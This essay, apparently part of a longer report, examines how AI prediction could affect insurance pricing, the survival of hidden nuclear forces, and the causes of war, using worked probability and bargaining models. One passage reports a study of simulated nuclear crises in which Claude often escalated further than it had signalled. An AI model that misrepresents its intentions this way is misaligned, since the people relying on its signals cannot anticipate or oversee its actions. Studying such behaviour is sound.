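*AI model may predict pancreatic cancer risk up to 5 years* (O'Sullivan, 2026) describes a model that uses health records and laboratory results to identify people at higher risk of pancreatic cancer up to five years before diagnosis. Such predictions could matter a great deal, because about 44% of US patients survive five years if doctors find the cancer before it spreads, compared with 3% if it has reached distant organs. Part of that gap would exist even if treatment did nothing, because survival is counted from diagnosis and the first group is diagnosed earlier. The developers still have to test the model in a working health system.

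Prediction can also replace other kinds of protection. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2024), in *Prediction Machines, Insurance, and Protection*, argue that people often follow a fixed rule and pay to guard against the cases where it goes wrong, whereas good forecasts let them adapt to each case. For instance, a farmer who plants a hardy but low-yielding crop every year could plant it only before droughts. *The Two Faces of Information* also argues that public information helps people protect themselves by adjusting early, but adds that it makes risks harder to share. Under some conditions in its model, sharing risks is worth more than adjusting early, so even free and accurate public information does harm.

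Who pays for a loss partly determines whether the person at risk is warned. An insurer that has already agreed to cover a fire has good reason to tell the owner about faulty wiring, but one that hasn't yet signed a contract can simply refuse the customer, who may never learn why.

Better prediction can also make prices fairer, at least in the sense that people pay for their own risks. This is useful when people can reduce those risks. A homeowner who faces a high premium in a fire-prone valley may clear the brush or build somewhere else. Accurate prices can also bring back people whom an average price has driven out. In the death-spiral example, only the riskiest group ends up buying cover, at $5,000. If the insurer could tell the five groups apart, all of them would buy cover, and the riskiest group would still pay $5,000.

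When people can't change their risk, accurate prices mostly move money from the unlucky to the lucky. Conley's son had to tell car insurers his college major, his grades and whether he belonged to a fraternity, all of which he could partly control. Conley observes that many people see genes differently because nobody chooses them. The person who has 85 after a good forecast may feel she deserves it, but before the forecast she would have preferred a guaranteed 62.5.

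### Risks that would stay unpredictable

Insurance can work even when everyone's risk is known, as long as nobody knows whether the loss will happen while the policy lasts. Many losses will stay uncertain. A driver's record helps predict how often she will have accidents, but not whether another car will skid into hers on a particular evening. AI may use wiring and the dryness of nearby brush to predict which houses are most likely to burn, without being able to tell when a spark will land. Hail is even harder to predict, because weather forecasts lose detail so quickly that nobody is likely to know three months ahead which streets a storm will hit.

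Disease also involves chance, including random mutations as cells divide. Even on the high estimate for future genetic scores, Azevedo and colleagues calculate that genes and ordinary risk factors would explain only about 35% of the variation in women's susceptibility to breast cancer. But a disease can remain mostly unpredictable and still become hard to insure. Customers would know the predictable part of their risk and insurers wouldn't, so on the same estimate the implicit tax on breast cancer policies would be 109.8%, higher than any Hendren found, even in unravelled markets. If insurers could see the scores too, they could still sell cover against the rest of the risk, but prices would differ greatly from woman to woman.

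## Would nuclear deterrence survive if hidden forces could be found?

Nuclear deterrence would probably survive better detection as long as no attacker could be confident of finding every hidden weapon, because a single missed submarine could destroy the attacker's cities. Better detection could become dangerous well before then, though, if a state that feared its weapons would be found kept them ready to launch at the first warning of attack.

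Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. If both sides have it, striking first is suicidal. Missiles in hardened silos don't guarantee it, because satellites show where the silos are and an accurate warhead can destroy them. So states also hide weapons. Missile submarines stay underwater for months, and trucks move missiles between hiding places such as tunnels, bridges and camouflage nets. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines. Russia and China have mobile launchers as well as submarines, while the United States has submarines, silos and bombers.

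### Why finding most of them isn't enough

Suppose a country has four submarines at sea and an attacker has a 90% chance of locating each one. If the searches are independent, the chance of finding all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which leaves about a one-in-three chance that at least one escapes. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that each submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. If the chance of locating each submarine is 99%, the chance of finding all four rises to about 96%.

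Whether 96% is enough depends on the stakes. If suffering retaliation would be 50 times as bad for the attacker as complete success would be good, attacking is worthwhile only when the chance of complete success is above 50/51, or about 98%. The attacker would then need to locate each submarine with a probability of about 99.5%, even if it sank every one it found.

The hider has this protection only if the searches can fail separately. Suppose the attacker has one detection method, with a 90% chance of working everywhere and a 10% chance of working nowhere. Each submarine still has a 90% chance of being found, but the attacker now finds either all of them or none.

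| How the attacker searches | Chance of finding all 4 | Chance of finding all 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate searches, 90% each | 66% | 35% |
| Separate searches, 99% each | 96% | 90% |
| One method with a 90% chance of working everywhere | 90% | 90% |

Building more submarines helps if an attacker has to find each one separately, but not if a single method can find them all. That method could be a sensor, but it could also be hacking into a navy's patrol plans, which might reveal where every submarine was going. Adding a different kind of weapon that the method can't find would help, which is one reason to have missiles on land as well as at sea.

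The single method also has a 10% chance of missing all four submarines, compared with 1 in 10,000 for separate searches that each have a 90% chance of success. An attacker would want to know beforehand whether its searches would fail together or independently, but it can't rehearse a surprise attack on a rival's entire fleet. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who joined Winter-Levy on the podcast, doubted that a president would trust an AI system to locate all of China's nuclear weapons.

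### Why the ocean still hides submarines

Seawater blocks radar and absorbs light within a short distance, so navies mostly search by sound. Passive sonar picks up noise from a submarine's machinery and propeller. Active sonar sends out pulses and picks up their echoes, but a submarine can usually detect the pulses from much further away than the searcher can detect the echoes, and can then avoid the searcher. Submarines are now so quiet that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French one did in the Atlantic in 2009.

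*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) explains that searching a large area involves thousands or millions of decisions every hour about whether a sound is a submarine or noise. Suppose software makes a million of these decisions an hour and mistakes noise for a submarine once in 10,000 times. It will raise 100 false alarms an hour, though there may be only four real submarines to find. Requiring stronger evidence reduces the false alarms but also makes the software miss faint submarines.

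Movement makes the search harder still. A searcher can find a stationary object for certain by sweeping the whole area once, but a submarine may move into a part already searched. Under the standard formula for random search, the chance of finding it rises to about 63% after the time needed for one full sweep and about 95% after three times as long, but never reaches 100%.

After finding a submarine, the searcher has to keep track of it. One hour after detection, a submarine moving at five knots could be anywhere within an area of about 270 square kilometres. After ten hours, that area grows to about 27,000 square kilometres. To disarm a rival, an attacker needs good current positions for all of the rival's submarines at the same time.

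American submarines have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Chinese and Russian submarines are easier to detect and must pass near US allies to reach the open ocean, so they mostly stay close to home, where aircraft, ships and mines can protect them. Stefanick argues that new sensors will help the navies protecting these submarines more than the navies hunting them, because a navy can install and maintain sensors much more easily near its own coast than near a rival's. He expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years.

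### What new sensors could add

A newer study of whether technology could make the oceans "transparent" reaches a similar conclusion. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, finds that only one of the technologies in this debate, AI applied to passive sonar, can improve detection, and that its improvements are gradual. He considers a threat to missile submarines in the coming decades highly unlikely. An earlier presentation of his research, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, gives his reasons. (SSBN is the US Navy's term for a nuclear-powered submarine that carries ballistic missiles.)

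| Technology | What it would detect | Sanchez's assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantum sensors | Small distortions in magnetic fields, for example | Don't address what limits detection today |
| Advanced acoustic sensors | Sound | Don't address what limits detection today |
| Sensors in space | Traces at the surface, such as wakes | Would need advances far beyond what seems plausible |
| Lidar | Laser light reflected from the submarine | Would need advances far beyond what seems plausible |
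| AI applied to passive sonar | Faint patterns in recorded sound | A real but gradual improvement |

A more sensitive magnetic sensor also picks up more natural background variation. *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, an MIT bachelor's thesis, concludes that quantum sensors are unlikely to destabilize deterrence because submarines are hard to distinguish from this background.

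Water absorbs light quickly, which limits how deep lidar can reach. Suppose the light loses half its strength every 20 metres. A pulse that travels down to a submarine at 200 metres and back loses half its strength 20 times, so at most about a millionth of it returns. A laser ten times as powerful would reach only about 33 metres deeper.

AI improves sonar by recognizing fainter sounds. Sound that spreads evenly in all directions falls to a quarter of its strength when the distance doubles, so software that could recognize a signal four times fainter would double a sensor's range. If the range rose from 5 to 10 kilometres, covering 30 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 95,000 sensors instead of 380,000. This is a large reduction, but the ocean would still be far from transparent.

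Navies are already using such software. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) describes a July exercise near Hawaii in which helicopters dropped floating sonar sensors and Lockheed Martin's SensorMAX system helped their crews identify targets. Lockheed Martin says a crew could monitor eight sensors at once, twice as many as before, and operators could retrain the AI on a new sound in under five minutes. These figures show that crews can process more data and adapt faster, but not that they can hear a quiet submarine from further away.

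A 2025 article from City St George's, a university in London, suggested that AI could help submarine hunters predict where a submarine will go, much as meteorology progressed from observing the weather to forecasting it. Such a forecast could narrow a search, but a submarine's captain, unlike the weather, can react to being predicted.

Sanchez relied on unclassified research, and navies don't publish their best results. His study is good evidence against the known proposals for finding submarines, but weaker evidence about methods that AI might invent. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) concludes with similar caution that the laws of physics keep the seas far from transparent "for now".

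### Mobile missiles are more exposed

AI is likely to find missile trucks before it finds submarines, because radar and cameras work much better through air than through water. The United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and China displays its launchers in parades, so many photographs of them are public. Sorting through such material is a proven use of AI.

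Finding a launcher helps an attacker only if the information is fresh. Suppose the launcher is on a truck that can drive at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction. Half an hour after a satellite sees it, the truck could be anywhere within about 1,250 square kilometres. If the delay is only three minutes, the area is a hundred times smaller. The attacker could cover that area with far fewer warheads, although the truck can keep moving while the warheads are in flight. Doubling the truck's speed would quadruple the area, so driving faster is a useful defence.

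In peacetime, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, where an attacker already knows their positions. Once the launchers disperse in a crisis, the attacker has to track all of them deep inside enemy territory.

### What a large AI lead could change

The main argument that AI could break deterrence is that it could make a disarming attack affordable. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) says the obstacles to such an attack have always been expensive, but not physically impossible, to overcome. By the mid-2030s, he argues, AI could do most of the engineering and paperwork that make weapons and satellites expensive, cutting their cost by a factor of ten. A country far ahead in AI could then afford huge constellations of radar and lidar satellites, fleets of underwater drones to follow submarines, and tens of thousands of missile interceptors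 in orbit.

In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of the argument, Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind of attack. Most submarines would be in port and most mobile launchers in their garrisons, so the attacker would have to find only a few submarines at sea. If two were at sea and the attacker had an independent 90% chance of finding each, it would have an 81% chance of finding both. Missiles from submarines near the coast could hit inland targets in under ten minutes, while the defender's leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the attack and order a response.

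Interceptors would have to stop any warheads launched by surviving forces. Pimpale says that the United States has only 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of success. If it fired four at each incoming warhead and their failures were independent, it could engage 11 warheads, with about a 63% chance of stopping them all. One surviving submarine could launch many more. Pimpale therefore assumes a much larger system, with about 100,000 interceptors in space.

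To show how cheaper engineering could matter, Pimpale imagines that a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so defending costs far more than attacking, and then that the interceptor's cost falls to $100,000. That is a hundredfold drop, but he forecasts a tenfold one, which would only bring the cost of an interceptor down to that of a missile. The attacker could also add decoys that cost much less than either.

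The underwater part of the plan is also doubtful. Pimpale says drones are currently limited by the difficulty of operating on their own, which AI could solve. But in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026), Bruce Jones of Brookings points to physical limits on their range, speed and long-distance communication. Just crossing the Atlantic or Pacific takes a lot of space, energy and computing power. The US Navy's large Orca drone is about five years late, and Jones says the US has no major operational programme for large underwater drones.

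AI is advancing faster than Pimpale expected. He forecast that it would complete multi-day tasks independently in the early 2030s, but in November 2026 the evaluator METR reported that public models could succeed about half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. This makes his forecast of cheap engineering more plausible, though factories, tests and rocket launches may not speed up as much. He estimates that a country with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to turn that lead into a disarming capability.

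### What earlier scares showed

Strategists have worried before that a counterforce attack, one aimed at an enemy's weapons rather than its cities, could disarm a country. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. Pimpale writes that by the 1980s the Navy could track almost all of them, while Winter-Levy says its advantage was never great enough for a disarming attack. The Soviet navy built quieter submarines and kept them in protected waters near home, and no war followed. That is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the Soviet Union also had more than a thousand missiles in silos.

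In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that better sensors and more accurate missiles were making nuclear forces vulnerable again. Accuracy helps only if the attacker can find its target. It matters partly because the radius of destruction grows only with the cube root of a bomb's explosive power, so a missile that lands twice as close to a silo needs about an eighth of the power to destroy it. Pimpale uses Lieber and Press's work to argue that an attack on weapons could kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which might make leaders more willing to order one.

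China's experience suggests that deterrence can work without a guaranteed second strike. Wu Riqiang, in *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), modelled attacks on China's forces as they were in 1984, 2000 and 2010 and found that retaliation was far from assured. He argues that China relied on the attacker's uncertainty about whether its strike would succeed. Those estimates are now out of date, because China has since built about 300 new missile silos and is making its submarines quieter. Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*, calls its build-up arguably the most consequential expansion of undersea power since the Cold War. But a state that still relied on an attacker's uncertainty would have the most to lose from an AI that removed it.

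### When finding gets ahead of hiding

Winter-Levy and Lalwani take a position between Sanchez's and Pimpale's. They think AI probably won't end deterrence, because states will respond to each improvement in detection. But they worry that countries could be temporarily vulnerable if a rival's AI improved faster than they could adapt, especially if AI went from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months.

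The rivals' ability to respond depends heavily on whether they can see the improvement. They would notice thousands of new satellites or sensors on the seabed and have time to respond. But an AI that found launchers in data a country already collected could work without any visible change, so the rivals might not know that they needed to respond. Similarly, Bob in Kuhn poker keeps playing his old strategy because he doesn't know that Ann can see his card.

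Even then, the country with the new ability would have to plan an attack around it, which usually takes much longer than a technical breakthrough. Its leaders might also refuse to use it. Winter-Levy points out that when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it didn't attack the Soviet Union.

Strategists also disagree about how much an imperfect attack would achieve. In the classic theory of mutual assured destruction, destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. But US policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If leaders think this way, detection could influence a crisis long before it could find every weapon, because it would make threats to escalate more believable. A calculation based on finding all four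 submarines would then understate the danger.

### Why the danger can come first

A state that expects its rival to find its weapons has reason to act before that happens. It can send more submarines to sea and more launchers onto the roads. If an attacker has an independent 90% chance of finding each submarine, putting six at sea instead of two lowers the attacker's chance of finding them all from 81% to 53%. But dispersal can look like preparation for an attack, and launchers have more accidents when they drive faster and more often.

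The state can also let lower-ranking commanders launch weapons if they lose contact with the leadership. In Britain's version of this, each missile submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country is destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Such arrangements make an attack on the leadership less useful, but more people or machines could then start a nuclear war by mistake.

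A state can also launch on warning, firing when its sensors report incoming missiles. A simple model shows why fear of discovery makes this more tempting. Let q be the probability that a warning is real, and c the probability that the state would lose its ability to retaliate if it waited through a real attack. Suppose that launching on a false alarm would be nine times as bad as losing that ability. The state then prefers to launch if q × c > 9 × (1 − q), or equivalently if q > 9 / (9 + c).

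If the state thinks its hidden forces are fairly safe, so that c is 10%, it launches only when it is at least 98.9% sure that the attack is real. If c is 90%, it launches when it is at least 90.9% sure. The highest risk it will accept of starting a nuclear war by mistake therefore rises from 1.1% to 9.1%. In this model, c is what the state believes, so this risk rises when the state thinks its forces have become easier to find, even if its rival can't find a single submarine.

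*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that beliefs about technological progress, as well as progress itself, affect the nuclear risks states will take. Such beliefs could be hard to correct. A country that can't find its rival's submarines has no easy way to prove it, and may not want to, because exaggerating its AI could make the rival feel exposed and give way in a dispute. The exaggeration could also make an accidental war more likely. If the country instead hides a real capability, its rival stays calm but leaves its weapons exposed.

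### Can AI hide weapons as well as find them?

Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI could improve military deception enough to offset better detection. A country hiding its forces can build fake launchers, jam sensors, or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. It can also feed misleading data to a rival that is training its AI.

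Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and 900 decoys. If an attacker can't tell them apart, it has to hit all 1,000. Now suppose AI correctly flags 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 10% of the decoys. The attacker then has 185 targets but misses five launchers. If the country improves its decoys so that the AI flags half of them, the number of targets rises to 545, and five launchers still escape. To catch those five, the attacker would have to treat nearly everything as a target. Decoys give the attacker more targets to hit, but the country's main protection is that it needs only a few launchers to survive.

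Mass-produced decoys can all fail at once, however, because they may share a flaw. If all 900 have engines that cool at the wrong rate, an AI that detects this can rule out every one of them. The hider may never find out, because it can't see what the rival's AI can detect.

If a navy chooses at random among 20 equally good patrol areas, a predictor will guess a submarine's area correctly only 5% of the time, but randomizing doesn't help against a drone that follows the submarine out of port.

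Sonar operators may also be able to retrain their software in minutes, while a submarine takes many years to design and build. Shephard's *US Navy weighs "Super Intelligence" role in designing a quieter SSN(X)* reports that the US Navy is considering using AI to help design a stealthier attack submarine but doesn't expect to order the first one until 2040. If a breakthrough in detection came sooner, the hider would have to rely on measures it could take quickly.

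Many of those measures are cheap and simple. A defender can hang nets over roads, dig tunnels or keep more submarines at sea without having AI as good as its rival's. Pimpale accepts that defenders could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, but expects a country with much better AI to find ways around them faster than the defender can invent new defenses. He may be right about decoys, which work only as long as the rival's software can't recognize them. Better software helps less against tunnels, because cameras can't record what is inside them for the AI to analyze.

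## Would states that could predict each other fight less?

States that could predict each other would probably fight fewer wars caused by one side misjudging the other, but they might fight more wars caused by one side foreseeing its own decline. Besides finding hidden weapons, leaders would want to know who would win a war, what the other side would fight for, and how the balance of power will change.

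### Why there is usually a deal better than war

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute territory worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning all of it, and the war costs each side 10. On average, A gets 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting and B gets 40 − 10 = 30. So any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

In the model from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), A wins with probability p, and war costs the two sides cA and cB as fractions of the prize. The possible deals give A a share between p − cA and p + cB. This range is as wide as the total cost of war, so a costlier war leaves more room for a deal. A stronger A gets a better deal, but a deal still exists. If A's chance of winning were 80% and war cost each side 10% of the prize, A's share could be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

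Suppose A's leaders think they have a 75% chance of winning, while B's leaders put A's chance at 40%. A expects 65 from war, so it won't accept less. B expects 50, so it won't let A have more than 50. No division satisfies both. An accurate forecast that A has a 60% chance restores the range of divisions acceptable to both, if both sides accept the forecast. The table also shows what happens if only one side accepts it.

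| Who accepts the forecast | Least A will take | Most B will give A | Possible deals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 65 | 50 | None |
| A only | 50 | 50 | Exactly 50 |
| B only | 65 | 70 | 65 to 70 |
| Both | 50 | 70 | 50 to 70 |

If only B learns the truth, B has to make the concessions, so it would like to convince A. But A's leaders have little reason to believe B when it says they are overconfident, because B would say so whether or not it was true.

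Fearon asks how sensible leaders could disagree so much about the odds. Wars are complicated, so leaders may reason differently about the same evidence, and AI could help a great deal with that. They may also have secrets, as Japan did before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russia's forces and knew how much its own army had improved. The Russians wouldn't have believed a boast about this, and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it. A forecaster could have helped only if both governments trusted it to give the odds without revealing the plan.

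Hidden strength can also prolong a war. In *Long Wars*, Baliga and Sjöström (2026) show that a strong state may get the large share it wants only after it has fought long enough to prove its strength. A forecast that both sides trusted might replace some of that proof.

### What the other side would fight for

Wars can start even when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose both know that A has a 60% chance of winning, but A doesn't know whether war would do 5 or 25 units of damage to B, with each equally likely. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

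B will accept a demand of up to 65 if its cost of war is 5, and up to 85 if its cost is 25. If A demands 65, it gets 65 for certain. If it demands 85, it gets 85 half the time and a war worth 50 to it the other half, for an average of 67.5. So A demands 85, which leads to war half the time.

If A could predict B's cost of fighting, it would demand 65 when that cost was low and 85 when it was high, and there would be no war. A's average would rise to 75. B would gain nothing, because A would always demand so much that B would do just as well by fighting.

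Prediction can also leave B worse off without preventing any war. Suppose there is a 70% chance that B's cost is 5. Without a predictor, A avoids the risk of war by demanding 65, which B accepts whatever its cost. With a predictor, A takes an extra 20 whenever B's cost is 25, as a seller could charge more after learning a buyer's limit.

B can't solve the problem by saying how much a war would hurt it, since it would claim to be hurt little whether or not that was true. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia wouldn't tolerate Austrian threats or military action against Serbia. Fearon explains that this had little effect on German leaders, who expected Russia to bluster whether or not it meant to fight. Germany's chancellor concealed how strongly he supported Austria, partly so that Germany wouldn't look like the aggressor, so Britain may not have seen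 the need for a stronger warning until 29 July. To be believed, a state usually has to do something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilizing its army, and that can itself bring war closer.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that bargaining failures like these come from incentives rather than a lack of ability, so more capable AI may not solve them by default. A predictor that used intercepted messages and past behaviour wouldn't have to rely on B's own claims, but B would then have a reason to manipulate whatever evidence the predictor used.

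A reliable record can also mislead. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes simulated nuclear crises between AI models. Claude did what it had signalled 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but it went further than it had signalled 70% of the time at middle levels and 60% of the time at high levels. A rival who judged Claude by its early moves would have badly underestimated how far it would escalate.

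### Predicting crises and predicting wars

When B's two possible costs are equally likely, an observer who knows everything A knows can say only that the chance of war is 50%. If a public sign showed that B's cost was low, A would see it too and demand only 65, so there would be no war.

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that the same is true of wars caused by private information in general. Leaders adjust their offers to whatever they know about the other side, so war results from something they didn't know. Outsiders may predict well which states will have a crisis, but they probably can't predict much better than chance which crises will become wars. Gartzke compares this to the stock market, where prices already reflect what investors know, so only surprises move them.

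If Gartzke is right, AI's success on public forecasting questions tells us little about whether it could foresee such wars. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) asked language models to assess the situation on 27 February 2026, just before the US military's Operation Epic Fury. The models recognized the danger but disagreed about the purpose of the American build-up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 considered it too large to be merely a signal, while other models saw it mainly as a way to gain leverage. Public reports couldn't settle that disagreement because it was about intentions. A single case is weak evidence for Gartzke's claim, but it shows how hard it is to infer intentions from public reports.

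Gartzke allows that a forecaster with access to both sides' secrets might predict wars, but such a forecaster might also prevent them. If A learned from it that B would fight rather than give up 85, A would demand less and there would be no war.

His argument also assumes that leaders make good use of what they know. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, agree that outsiders can't know what the parties don't, but they consider doubts about leaders' rationality the main challenge to the bargaining theory. If leaders regularly overrate their own soldiers or surround themselves with flatterers, an AI with only public information could still estimate the odds more accurately than they do.

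Better prediction may also lead states to create new secrets. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War*, study two states that start with no private information and then invest in their armed forces. Each has an incentive to keep the other guessing about its strength, even though this creates a risk of war. AI itself is easy to hide, because satellites can reveal weapons and data centres but not which algorithms the data centres are running (Delaney, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*).

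A state may not know its own strength either, and making it easier to find out can make war more likely. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models a state that can secretly spend resources to learn its strength before a rival makes it an offer. If learning takes too many resources, the state stays ignorant and there is no war. If learning takes few, the state always finds out, and it fights if it is too strong to accept the offer. The risk of war is highest in between, when the rival can't tell whether the state has learned anything. The rival may then make a low offer that only a state aware of its own weakness would accept. So if AI gradually made it easier for states to assess their own strength, the risk of war could rise before it fell.

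### When a forecast is a reason to attack

Suppose A has a 40% chance of winning a war against B this year, but both sides foresee that its chance will rise to 70% next year and stay there. The disputed territory yields 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of that. If B fights now, it has a 60% chance of winning territory that yields 80 a year, which is worth 48 a year on average. If B waits, A can insist on the 56 a year it could then expect from a war, which would leave B with 44.

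Both would be better off if they agreed to take 50 each every year, since A would get an average of only 32 from a war now. But A will want more than 50 once it is stronger, and nobody can make it keep its promise. A also can't compensate B enough in advance. Even if A let B have the full 100 this year, B would get only 52 more than from fighting, and would then get 4 less than from fighting every year after that. Those losses would cancel the gain after 13 years, so B attacks now if it cares enough about the distant future.

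Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives a simple condition for this. Let Δ be the rise in the rival's chance of winning, and d the fraction of the prize that war destroys. A sufficiently patient declining state fights if

Δ × (1 − d) > d.

When war destroys a fifth of the prize, it fights if Δ is more than 25 percentage points.

Fearon, who had analyzed such preventive wars earlier, emphasizes that the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept once it is weaker, even if it doesn't fear a later attack. In his model, the war happens partly because the two sides agree about how their relative power will change.

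A better forecast can therefore cause a war. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that A will become stronger, and that B always offers A just enough to prevent a war. A then gets 32 a year if it stays weak and 56 if it becomes strong. By waiting, B expects an average of 56 a year, more than the 48 it would get by fighting, so it doesn't attack. A patient B attacks only when it is more than 83% sure that A's power will rise.

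| | Chance of war | A's yearly average | B's yearly average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody can forecast A's rise | 0 | 44 | 56 |
| Both sides have a perfect forecast | 50% | 32 | 58 |

B gains a little from the perfect forecast, but A loses much more.

An early forecast could also help if it gave A time to limit its growth. As long as A's chance of winning stayed at or below 65%, B would have no reason to attack. A would get up to 52 a year in peace, more than the 32 it could expect from a war now. But B would need a way to check that A was staying within that limit.

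Powell argues that more information made war more likely in the 1930s. Britain was at first very unsure how much Hitler wanted and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, British leaders became increasingly confident that he wanted more than they were willing to concede. If they had known this before 1939, they might have fought sooner.

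Gartzke doubts that many wars begin as preventive wars. He argues that if a settlement can eventually end such a war, states that foresaw that settlement could agree to something similar without fighting. If no settlement can end it, the war must continue until one side can't fight, and that prospect should deter both sides. Fearon, however, cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

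Forecasts of AI progress could have the same effect. Pimpale warns that a state far ahead in AI could disarm a nuclear-armed rival. A nuclear power that believed this would have a reason to act before a rival got that far ahead, even if Pimpale were wrong.

### Leaders who gain when their country loses

The calculations so far treat each state as a single person, but the leader who decides on war may not bear the losses from it. In the first example, A's average payoff from war is 50, which is 60 minus the 10 it loses by fighting. Suppose A's leader bears none of that loss, and a war would win him support at home that he values at 15. War is then worth 60 + 15 = 75 to him, but B won't offer more than 70. He may want a war even though both countries would be better off with a deal.

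An accurate forecast wouldn't change the leader's mind, because he hasn't made a mistake about the odds. It might change his incentives if the public saw the forecast, expected the war to go badly, and blamed him for it. But people would have to trust the forecast more than they trusted him, which is hard to imagine in a dictatorship that controls the news.

### Attacked despite correct intelligence

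Even correct intelligence may not prevent a needless attack. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) models a regime that secretly decides whether to build a nuclear bomb. If it has no bomb, it can open its facilities to inspectors and so avoid an attack. If it keeps them closed, its enemy receives an intelligence report on whether the regime has a bomb, then decides whether to attack. Both sides know how often such reports are right.

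These are the payoffs in their main example, multiplied by 100, with the regime's first:

| | Enemy attacks | Enemy holds back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regime builds a bomb | 0, 70 | 100, 0 |
| Regime builds no bomb and stays closed | 10, 20 | 15, 100 |

There is a 90% chance that the regime finds inspections so humiliating that it would rather suffer an attack. Otherwise, inspections lower its payoff by only 1.5.

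Suppose the reports are 80% accurate. In equilibrium, the kind of regime that hates inspections builds a bomb 82% of the time, and the other kind of regime opens its facilities. So even after a report of no bomb, there is a 53% chance that a closed regime has one, and the enemy attacks 37.5% of the time. The enemy therefore attacks some regimes that have no bomb, even though the intelligence about them was right.

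The enemy can't avoid this by always believing the reports. If it did, the regime would always build a bomb, because it would get an average of 20 from building one and 14 from not building one. The possibility of an attack after a report of no bomb helps deter the regime from building one.

The next table applies their formulas to other levels of accuracy.

| Accuracy of reports | Chance of a bomb | Chance of attack on a closed regime after a correct report of no bomb | Overall chance of attack |
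| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 65% | 62% | 76% |
| 80% | 74% | 37.5% | 73% |
| 95% | 6% | 0 | 9% |
| 99% | 1% | 0 | 2% |

When the reports are 70% or 80% accurate, the regime has a fair chance of hiding a bomb, so it usually builds one. The enemy knows this and is quick to attack. Improving the reports from 70% to 80% accuracy makes a bomb more likely, because the enemy becomes less willing to attack after a report of no bomb.

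Behaviour changes sharply once accuracy passes about 86%. (The paper gives 81.8%, but its formula gives 85.7%.) The regime then rarely builds a bomb, because the enemy would probably find out. The enemy never attacks after a report of no bomb, and it sometimes holds back even after a report of a bomb, since almost half of these reports are false alarms. If the reports were perfect, there would be no bombs and no attacks.

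Both sides gain from better intelligence in this model. When accuracy increases from 80% to 95%, the average payoff of a regime that hates inspections rises from 12.5 to 14.8. Jelnov and colleagues suggest that a regime might even benefit from leaking information about itself.

They compare the model to Iraq in 2003. Saddam Hussein had no weapons of mass destruction but didn't cooperate fully with inspectors, and the United States invaded. The intelligence was wrong, however, so the example shows that a state can be invaded for refusing to prove its innocence, not that states attack when their intelligence is right.

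Highly accurate intelligence doesn't prevent the mistake in every version of the game. *Confronting an enemy with unknown preferences* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2018) adds a "provocateur", a regime without a bomb that wants to be attacked because an unjustified attack would win it sympathy. If the enemy thinks it is more likely facing an ordinary regime than a provocateur, then for some payoffs an ordinary regime either builds a bomb or opens its facilities, so closed facilities suggest a bomb. The provocateur builds nothing but keeps its facilities closed, and the enemy may attack even with almost perfect intelligence.

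Jamming the enemy's intelligence can also backfire. *Attacking a Nuclear Facility with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption* (Biran, Ma and Tauman, 2019) models a regime that can sometimes make its enemy's intelligence reports useless when it builds a bomb. Better jamming makes the enemy more willing to attack and lowers the regime's average payoff. The regime would do better to give up jamming if it could convince its enemy that it had.

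### When doubt protects the weak

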